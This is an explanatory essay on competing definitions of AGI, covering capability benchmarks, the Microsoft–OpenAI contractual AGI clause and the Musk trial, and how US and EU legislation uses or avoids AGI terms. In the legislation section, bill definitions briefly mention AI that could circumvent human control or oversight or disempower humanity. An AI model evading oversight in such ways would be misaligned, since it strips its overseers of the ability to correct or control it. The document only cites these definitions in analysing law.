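| Diagnosing from case notes | 1% | 91 | 99.9 |
| Planning a project | 40% | 65 | 86 |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | 100% | 55 | 55 |
| Drawing a floor plan | 20% | 40 | 88 |
| Remembering a client's wishes for months | 100% | 20 | 20 |

The last column follows from the two before it. If a share *s* of adults have the skill, and the system beats a share *p* of them as well as everyone without the skill, the share of all adults it beats is

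q = (1 − s) + s × p

For contracts, that is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.92, or 99.9 percent. The sixth-highest score in a column gives the system's level if "most" means six tasks, and the ninth-highest gives it if "most" means nine.

| "Most" means | Against skilled adults | Against all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Six tasks | 91, Expert | 99, Exceptional |
| Eight tasks | 55, Competent | 86, Competent |
| Nine tasks | 40, Emerging | 55, Competent |

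The same system can be placed at four of the five levels. Someone who thinks AGI should match the best people in each field might compare it only with the top tenth of skilled adults. A score of 91 would then beat only a tenth of that group, and the system would reach that group's median on three tasks.

Morris and colleagues specify skilled adults, which rules out the last column, but they deliberately leave the number of tasks open. They say that a system that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark has reached the level for practical purposes, but also that they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage". Six of the ten tasks would be a majority but probably not a very high percentage. The difference matters here because the system's scores are so uneven. If all ten lay between 91 and 98, the system would be Expert whether "most" meant six tasks or nine.

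One remedy is to grade breadth as well. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) objects that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing, and proposes five degrees of it. Similarly, one could report that the system is Expert on six tasks and Competent on eight, which is more informative than either rating alone.

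### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further by specifying both the tasks and their weights. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". To make this testable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The paper's version has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a score of 100 is AGI.

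| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These are old models, and Hendrycks and colleagues list no newer ones on the project's website.

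The total attracted criticism at once. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asked whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent, however high its other scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so a high score in one domain can offset a zero in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero. Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this, warning that a system with 90 points could still have a kind of amnesia and recommending that all ten scores be reported.

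But the weights affect only how close AGI seems, not when it arrives, because a system scores 100 only by getting full marks in every domain, whether memory is worth 10 points or 40. GPT-5 came about two and a half years after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so a straight line through the two totals reaches 100 in early 2029. Both models scored zero on memory storage, however, and a straight line through those scores stays at zero. Extrapolating the total to 100 therefore assumes progress in a domain where the scores show none.

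The "well-educated adult" standard is also stricter than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 points represents mastery of every tested dimension, well beyond a college degree.

"A Definition of AGI" defines AGI as "human-level" rather than "economy-level" AI. It reserves another term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Erik Brynjolfsson, a coauthor, also helped write the research agenda that defines transformative AI by productivity growth, so at least one economist uses a capability definition for AGI and an impact definition for transformative AI. Another coauthor is Marcus, whose cooking task requires a robot, though nothing in the paper's ten domains does.

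### DeepMind's second attempt

In March 2026 Google DeepMind returned to the problem with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), with Morris and Legg again among the coauthors. The paper draws on psychology for its own list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

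The paper replaces the single level with a profile that shows where a system falls in the human distribution for each faculty. This avoids the need to decide how many tasks count as "most". A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness, while one above the median in all ten matches at least half the human sample in each. The paper doesn't specify which profile would count as AGI, and its profiles are of hypothetical systems. Good tests were still missing for several faculties, including learning and social cognition.

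The human baseline also changed. It is now a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, instead of adults skilled at the task. In the ten-task example, this is roughly a move from the third column to the fourth. The change makes contract review much easier to pass, since few of the adults in such a sample are lawyers. But requiring every faculty is harder than requiring most tasks, and the system in the example would probably still fail because of its memory.

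Converting scores from the new baseline to the old one would be difficult. If 1 percent of adults are lawyers, a system that beats half of them beats 99.5 percent of all adults, and one that beats nine-tenths of them beats 99.9 percent. Competent and Expert are therefore only 0.4 percentage points apart when measured against all adults. A representative sample of 500 people would contain about five lawyers, far too few to measure that difference.

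Burnell and colleagues want private test questions and outside auditors. This partly answers a complaint in an assessment of AGI definitions, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). *Definitional alignment* praises the levels for treating generality and autonomy explicitly, but points out that the choice of benchmarks, certification and future revisions all remain tied to the laboratory that wrote them. Auditors can check a score, but they don't decide which humans AI systems are compared with, and DeepMind has already changed that comparison group once.

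The two psychological lists also treat tools and speed differently. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search as a workaround that can hide a bad memory. Burnell and colleagues would normally test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit that a history quiz with internet access no longer measures memory. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the total score, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on the hardware and the network.

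### Learning instead of skill

François Chollet, then at Google, had argued years earlier that adding up skills measures the wrong thing. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, so their chess is evidence that they can learn other things too. A chess program may owe everything to its programmers. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, says that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data, and that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires *new* skills. Without its averaging and weights, his formula comes down to a ratio:

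generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The numerator is larger the less a task resembles what the system has already encountered. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it went through while learning. If two systems both reached the 95th percentile at a task, one after ten examples and the other after ten million, Chollet would rate the first far higher. The levels framework would rate them the same on that task, although it also includes learning among the tasks a general system must do.

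Chollet's benchmark series, ARC-AGI, now applies this idea to games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures "action efficiency", the number of moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the series, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. It is the median number of moves among those who finished a level, so it excludes people who gave up. The number of moves also leaves out everything a model absorbed in training, which Chollet's measure counts too, so the games are meant to presuppose only very basic knowledge.

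Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects that Chollet still treats intelligence as a property of software. Bennett writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ the hardware that runs it, and f₃ the environment, including whoever judges the result. The same program can succeed or fail depending on the hardware or the judge, so a claim about the program alone means little.

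A result from September 2026 shows something similar. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scores 62.7 percent when it can carry forward only its visible notes, and 99.9 percent when OpenAI's software also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. (ARC Prize did not call either score AGI.) The change is in software rather than hardware, but it is still outside the model.

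Bennett defines AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to plan useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and decide when to stop exploring and use what it knows. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some more. Bennett also counts the data and energy a system needs as part of its adaptability.

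This avoids arbitrary weights but often gives no ranking. If an AI can review contracts but a human scientist can't, and the scientist can remember a client's wishes for months but the AI can't, neither counts as more adaptable. A forecast of Bennett's milestone is therefore a forecast of when AI will at least match a human scientist at everything, which could be much later than when it is better at most things.

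### Who chose the tasks?

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that scales like these present value judgments as technical decisions. "Intelligent" is what philosophers call a thick concept because, like "healthy", it both describes something and approves of it. Choosing the tasks for an intelligence test therefore involves judging which abilities are worth having.

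Their clearest example is physical work, which Morris and colleagues leave out even though it is no harder to measure than mental work. This brings the date of AGI forward, because a system could be an Expert AGI without being able to wash a patient or lay a brick. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the omission unexplained, which is a little unfair, since Morris and colleagues do say that most definitions focus on non-physical tasks and that robotics seems to lag behind. But the lag is a reason to expect AI to master physical work later, and has no bearing on whether such work belongs in general intelligence.

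They also doubt that one scale can serve all the purposes Morris and colleagues intend, which include comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Someone worried about pandemics might put nearly all the weight on a few biology skills that hardly matter to overall progress. A shared standard can also change what it measures, as when universities start to manage themselves to improve their rankings.

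I think the best reply is that a value judgment in the choice of tasks doesn't make the results a matter of opinion. Statisticians who compile a price index have to decide what goes in the shopping basket, but a household that never buys meat can work out its own index from the published prices. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten scores equally, but they say this is one of many possible configurations, and anyone who dislikes it can apply other weights. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could accept much of this, since they don't regard value-laden choices as a flaw and mainly want people to make them openly.

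The reply doesn't yet help the levels framework, which has no list of tasks to reweight. It also fails for anything that nobody tested. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll tradition recognizes up to 16 broad abilities, and according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues excluded the six physical or sensory ones, a group that covers abilities such as smell, touch and movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensory and motor ability half the total weight:

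G = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

Each score runs from 0 to 1, so a model with perfect cognitive scores and no body gets 0.5. Reweighting the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI* could not reproduce that number, because none of the ten scores measures whether the system can move.

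## The Microsoft–OpenAI contract: AGI as a trigger for rights

For almost seven years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract under which one of them would lose its rights to a technology when AGI arrived. This gave AGI a trigger definition, meaning one that, when met, changes legal or contractual rights and duties. Researchers who disagree about whether AGI must include physical work can publish two scores and let readers choose, but the parties to such a contract have to settle on one answer.

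### From a charter to a license

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. The charter states OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and by AGI it means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide for itself whether the condition was met, and no other company's rights depended on its decision.

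That changed in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the laboratory could license any given technology but did not have to. Limiting the licenses to pre-AGI technologies let OpenAI take Microsoft's money without promising it AGI, which the charter reserved for everybody.

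The contract stayed secret until May 2026, when it became an exhibit in a trial. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that it defines AGI in almost exactly the charter's words. But in the 2019 announcement Brockman had described AGI as a system that can master a field to the world-expert level, and master more fields than any one human. An AI that excelled at physics, law and composing music but couldn't lay bricks might fit Brockman's description and fail the contract's. An AI slightly better than the typical worker at most jobs would meet the contract's definition but not Brockman's, because it wouldn't be a world expert in anything.

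OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, described the terms of Microsoft's 2020 license to the language model GPT-3 in *Complaint* (Musk, 2024). He said that the nonprofit's board made the decision and that Microsoft had no rights to anything the board judged to be AGI.

### What $100 billion measured

In December 2024, The Information reported that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement added this financial test to the charter's definition, so a system would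 have had to meet both.

The figure came from a limit on investors' returns, not a measure of intelligence. At the time, OpenAI capped what each investor could earn, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unofficial digest of court filings, lists Microsoft's caps as $20 billion for its 2019 investment, $12 billion for 2021 and $60 billion for 2023. These add up to $92 billion, and other early investors may account for the rest. Under the test, Microsoft therefore wouldn't lose its rights until OpenAI had AI capable of generating enough profit to pay it in full.

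The AGI test was harder to apply than it looks because it required only the *ability* to generate the profits. OpenAI could have claimed that a new model passed before the model had earned anything, and somebody would then have had to forecast its sales and costs for years ahead. The threshold may also have been rising, if it followed the caps. In Ithildin's digest, the $60 billion cap grows by 20 percent a year from January 2025, which would make it 60 × 1.2⁴, or about $124 billion, by January 2029. Microsoft's total would then be about $156 billion. OpenAI was still losing money, and The Decoder notes that it didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

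Profit is also a poor proxy for generality. Apple has earned about $100 billion in a single year, mostly from phones. And a company with a fully general AI might earn little from it if rivals had one too and competition drove down prices.

### A panel, and then no clause

By 2025 the two companies disagreed about how close AGI was. OODA Loop, summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they could soon declare AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, doubted that anyone could reach that benchmark, and Microsoft wanted the clause removed.

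The two chief executives also meant different things by AGI. According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, Nadella dismissed claims to have reached AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10 percent. That test defines AGI by its impact, as economists do with transformative AI, whereas the contract's wording concerned what a system could do. In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder recalls, and two months later his company signed another agreement that depended on it.

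Fortune reports that OpenAI's power to decide alone when AGI had been reached had caused tension, and that Microsoft feared a premature declaration. Under the agreement OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft also won a license to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any built after AGI. So AGI would no longer take the models away from Microsoft, as the 2019 limit was meant to do, but it would still end several of Microsoft's other rights.

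On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, a rival of Microsoft in cloud computing. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged, but they didn't give the definition.

Two months later, on April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that made its payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The two sets of terms compare as follows.

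| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of the license | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
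| Developers' access to OpenAI's models through other clouds | Only after AGI, with a few exceptions | Allowed |

Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead. So did Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, and Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*. All three inferred this, since the announcement doesn't mention AGI. The inference is strong for the payments, which now have an end date, and for exclusivity, which no longer exists, but weaker for the research methods, which the announcement doesn't cover. The day before the announcement, Altman had published new principles for OpenAI, which put less weight on AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

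### Why sign a vague trigger at all?

Negotiating a precise definition takes work before signing, and that work may prove unnecessary because the event may never happen while the contract is in force. A vague definition lets the parties sign and postpone an argument they may never need to have. This was a reasonable risk in 2019, when the best language models wrote passable paragraphs and nobody had to decide whether they outperformed humans at most economically valuable work.

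The two sides may also have valued the clause very differently. If Microsoft thought AGI was decades away, it was giving up something it considered almost worthless, while OpenAI was keeping what it cared about most. Nadella's later skepticism fits this explanation, though it doesn't show what Microsoft's negotiators believed in 2019. A precise definition would have allowed the same trade, but a vague one also let each side sign with its own idea of AGI in mind.

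The cost of postponing the argument rises with the money involved. Suppose a company pays a share *s* of its annual revenue *R* until AGI, and the two sides' readings of "AGI" put its arrival *d* years apart. The sum in dispute is

s × R × d

Suppose the revenue share is one-fifth and two readings of the definition give dates two years apart (both figures are invented). The dispute is then worth $4 million if revenue is $10 million a year, and $20 billion if revenue is $50 billion a year, although the definition is no vaguer. A dispute also becomes more likely as revenue grows. If its probability rises from 5 percent to 50 percent, the expected amount at stake rises from $200,000 to $10 billion.

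Some of these problems arise before anyone declares AGI. As long as OpenAI could declare AGI on its own, it had leverage in every other negotiation, and Microsoft was building products on a license that OpenAI could cut short.

### Three repairs

The profit test, the panel and the amendment each dealt with a different part of the problem.

The profit test defined AGI by how much money a system could make, which the companies were better equipped to judge than its intelligence. Microsoft gained the most, since OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's access by pointing to an impressive but unprofitable model. For OpenAI, the clause was no longer connected to its mission. Microsoft would have kept its rights to a system that could do nearly all human work but couldn't earn enough, which is exactly the kind of technology the 2019 limit was supposed to withhold.

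The panel took away OpenAI's power to decide alone, and was a better way than a profit figure to judge what a system can do. But a panel works best when its members already share a standard, as doctors largely do when they certify that a patient is unfit for work. AI researchers have no such standard. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI came with the early language models, and Bach, who wants systems that learn from far less text, would probably vote differently on the same evidence, so the choice of members would more or less have decided the outcome. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies named no members and published no criteria. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella made it clear that they didn't share a definition either.

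The panel also gave Microsoft a check on a premature declaration, but apparently no way to force an overdue one. OpenAI would usually have wanted to declare early, because verification would end its payments to Microsoft. But it had one reason to wait, because a declaration would lift the limits on how much computing power Microsoft could use to build its own AGI with OpenAI's technology.

Removing AGI from the payment terms gave both companies a latest possible end date for the payments, but each gave up some protection. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have stopped paying as soon as the panel verified AGI, even in 2027. Now it pays through 2030 unless it reaches the cap first. Microsoft would have kept collecting until the panel verified AGI, but now the payments stop in 2030 even if AGI has not been achieved. OpenAI's remarks about AGI in September 2026 therefore had no effect on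 what it owed Microsoft.

The public may also have lost a protection, because the 2019 limit was meant to keep the most powerful systems out of a single corporation's control and an end date does not do that. But most of that protection had already ended in October 2025, when Microsoft's license came to include models built after AGI. The April amendment mainly removed the clause's remaining role in dividing money and customers.

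### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to get a court to apply the trigger when OpenAI had not. In his complaint of February 29, 2024, he alleged that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license. He called it better at reasoning than average humans. It had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th on a verbal test for graduate school applicants, and 77 percent on an advanced exam for sommeliers. He also quoted Microsoft researchers who thought GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early version of AGI.

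The argument is weak under the charter's definition. A bar exam tests only a small part of a lawyer's job, and nobody had shown that GPT-4 could do most jobs better than people, let alone with a high degree of autonomy. The Microsoft researchers had also qualified their claim with the words "yet still incomplete". The argument is stronger under the looser definition in Musk's own complaint, a machine with "intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". By that standard, the breadth of the exam results is some evidence. In a later court filing, OpenAI (2025) still described its mission as developing AGI, which suggests that it didn't think it had already done so.

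By Musk's own account, the contract left OpenAI's board to decide whether the company had attained AGI, and the board had not found that it had. He therefore challenged the board too. Most of its members had left after it fired Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days. Musk alleged that Altman had picked their replacements with Microsoft's approval, and that the new members lacked the expertise to make the decision. When a contract leaves a vague term to one party's judgment, people who dislike the decision can question that party's independence as well as the definition.

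Musk withdrew that suit and filed another in federal court in August 2024, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. The trial began on the day of the April 2026 amendment. By then, his main claims were that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, neither of which required him to prove that any model was AGI.

People at the trial often talked about AGI but said little about what it meant. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk recalled that OpenAI's for-profit arm was supposed to cease to exist once AGI was "figured out". That might mean when someone builds AGI or when someone knows how to build it. Michigan Public's *In court, Elon Musk accuses OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk also asked whether people really wanted Microsoft to control AGI. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders didn't think any one person should control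 it. The same worry appears in the emails in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), where Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk in 2017 that his proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They could all argue about who should control AGI without agreeing on a threshold because they were imagining a system far beyond any borderline case.

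One exhibit is a March 2026 post in which Musk wrote that Tesla "will be one of the companies to make AGI". This seems to imply that AGI was still to come, whereas his 2024 complaint claimed that OpenAI had already reached it. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because OpenAI could have reached AGI before Tesla.

On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the limitation period as three years. The jury was only advisory, but AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed along with them. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The court never reached the merits, and even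 then it would have been deciding what Altman and Brockman owed to a charity, which did not require deciding whether GPT-4 or anything else was AGI.

### Did the vagueness help?

The case in favor is that the partnership happened and benefited both companies. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. Muppidi and Holmes, writing in The Information, estimate that Microsoft has already taken in more than double that in new revenue from related services, and its stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025. OpenAI got the money and computers it needed to build its models. If the two companies had insisted in 2019 on defining AGI with a list of tasks and a passing score, they might have argued for months or given up.

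But the benefit may have come from having an exception for AGI at all, rather than from its vagueness. OpenAI needed an exception to reconcile the deal with its charter, and a crude but precise one might have worked as well. There is no public sign that the companies tried and failed to write a sharper definition, and they seem to have copied the one they used from a mission statement.

The clause caused tension between the companies even though OpenAI never declared AGI, so the opposite reading is right that the vague term led to conflict. It is less convincing in claiming that only deletion could end that conflict. The panel was in place for only six months and never had a declaration to judge, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. AGI also wasn't the only source of friction. Foley notes that OpenAI had already made cloud deals with Google and Amazon, and that Microsoft had hinted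 at disputing the Amazon deal. The April amendment settled that problem too, and the companies might have renegotiated for that reason alone.

The vagueness probably helped on balance in 2019, when it had almost no drawbacks. Much of the later trouble arose because OpenAI also had the power to decide alone whether it had reached AGI. Microsoft would have had less to fear from a vague standard applied by a trusted outside judge, or from a precise one that OpenAI applied itself.

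Some investors still use the term. The Daily Star's column cites a report by The Information that part of Amazon's contribution to OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in early 2026 could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. If either event is enough, the companies can keep the term in the contract at little risk, because anyone can tell when a company has gone public, and if OpenAI does that first, nobody will have to decide whether it has built AGI.

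## Legislation: when lawmakers define AGI and when they avoid it

A badly chosen term in a statute may bind a company for years, because the company can't renegotiate it as Microsoft and OpenAI could renegotiate their AGI clause once it became a nuisance. When legislators write a duty that a company can breach, they nearly always base it on something other than AGI, although American politicians do use the word. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, the Democratic senator Adam Schiff (2026) asked whether Congress was asleep as the country hurtled "towards AGI and the unknown".

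A simple way to check what a term does in a law is to cross it out and see whose obligations change.

### Terms that only order a study

The term "artificial general intelligence" appears in at least one US statute, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026. Congress passes an NDAA every year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the few "must-pass" bills, which makes it a convenient place to add AI provisions, and the 2026 act has nearly two dozen. One of them, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the secretary of defense to set up a committee of senior Pentagon officials by April 1, 2026. The committee must write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also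 study which technologies could lead to AGI and whether adversaries are pursuing it. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

The section defines "innovation ecosystem" but not "artificial general intelligence", a term it uses four times. The missing definition does little harm because the deadlines are calendar dates, so the committee can meet and report without deciding whether AGI has arrived. If its members disagree about what AGI means, they can include both views in the report. If the phrase were deleted, the same officials would still have to meet every three months and study advanced AI.

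Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal did write a definition, in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. In their bill, "artificial superintelligence" is AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of these characteristics:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives.
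- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "most domains or tasks".
- It can potentially modify itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which poses unprecedented risks to humanity.

The name is misleading because a system only has to match humans to meet the definition. DeepMind reserves "superintelligence" for general systems that outperform every human, so this definition is closer to what most people call AGI.

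No company's duties under the bill depend on the term "superintelligence". The bill would require developers to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would be liable to a fine of at least $1 million a day. These rules cover any "advanced artificial intelligence system", defined as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. "Superintelligence", one of the bill's loosest terms, comes up again only in the program's research tasks. Officials would help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence, and would study options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization", the most drastic idea in the bill.

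The same bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" even more loosely. The definition includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which arguably covers a customer-service chatbot that helps somebody with their homework. This wording might waste testers' time, but it wouldn't put the chatbot's owner in breach, because the program would only collect data on how likely such incidents are. The Senate referred the bill to a committee on the day it was introduced and has taken no further action, according to *S. 2938* on the tracker Legisletter.

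### What the duties attach to

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, comes closest to regulating generality. It covers any "general-purpose AI model", meaning one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. They have heavier duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the European Commission decides partly by comparing the model with the most advanced ones on record.

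The word "general" can therefore support a legal duty, but the Act contains no test of whether a model is as good as a human. The first chatbots to attract a mass audience were general-purpose in the European sense, yet they fell well short of AGI by nearly everyone's definition.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, takes a similar approach. It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model above the same training threshold as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier laws that New York and Illinois have since passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*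 compares several American and international schemes and finds that they converge on how to govern AI, apparently including the use of incident reports, but diverge on what to govern.

Three federal proposals were under discussion in early December 2026. The oldest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text opens with 22 definitions, none of them for AGI or superintelligence. Its definition of "foundation model" follows California's almost word for word. Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

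*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a dangerous model. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

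The sponsors of both newer proposals describe their subject as "frontier" AI. Schiff had warned of AGI in September, but in a release that Targeted News Service carried on December 3, he presented the MONITOR Act as oversight of "frontier development". Rep. Sara Jacobs' office likewise promises safety requirements for "frontier artificial intelligence" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

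The SAFE AI draft also shows how a legislator can regulate progress toward AGI without naming it. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, require companies to set and respect limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities". The center would need a scale for measuring that growth, but it wouldn't have to decide where AGI lies on it. The disputes over DeepMind's levels suggest that choosing a scale would still be difficult.

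None of the three is law, and their prospects are uncertain. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### A ban on superintelligence

The main exception is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that relies on the term "artificial superintelligence" to define what it bans. According to their summary, nobody could develop or deploy such a system. A person who tried could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty". A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence.

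On September 3, Sanders and Casar announced forthcoming legislation that would ban AI meeting either of their two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes "undermining the U.S. government". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not yet released the full text, which may be tighter than the summary.

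| Measure | Operative term | What depends on it | Who applies it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "General-purpose AI model" | Documentation, copyright and training-data duties | European Commission | In force |
| California SB 53 | "Frontier model" | Safety framework, incident reports | Attorney general and courts | In force |
| US defense act, section 1535 | "Artificial general intelligence", undefined | A study and a report | The committee itself | In force until the end of 2027 |
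| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "Advanced artificial intelligence system" | Testing, ban on untested deployment, fines | Department of Energy | In committee |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "Artificial superintelligence" | Research and advice to Congress | Department of Energy | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | "Frontier model" | Safety frameworks, audits | Commerce Department, licensed assessors | Revised version proposed |
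| MONITOR Act | "Frontier" AI, in the sponsor's description | Approval before release | Commerce Department, independent assessors | Announced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | "Frontier" AI, in the sponsors' description | Government testing, safety standards | Commerce Department | Discussion draft |
| Sanders–Casar ban | "Artificial superintelligence" | Prohibition, prison | New federal agency and courts | Announced September 3 |

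Terms that compare AI with humans appear mainly where the law orders a study. This pattern is based on only a handful of texts, mostly American, and one of them is a clear counterexample. Vague wording in general doesn't follow the pattern, since European companies have to comply with a rule that uses the imprecise term "significant generality".

### What a legal trigger needs

Lawmakers can commission a study on a vague question because the study can clarify it, but a legal duty has to be workable from the day it takes effect. The people it covers need notice of what it requires, and someone has to be able to apply it based on evidence.

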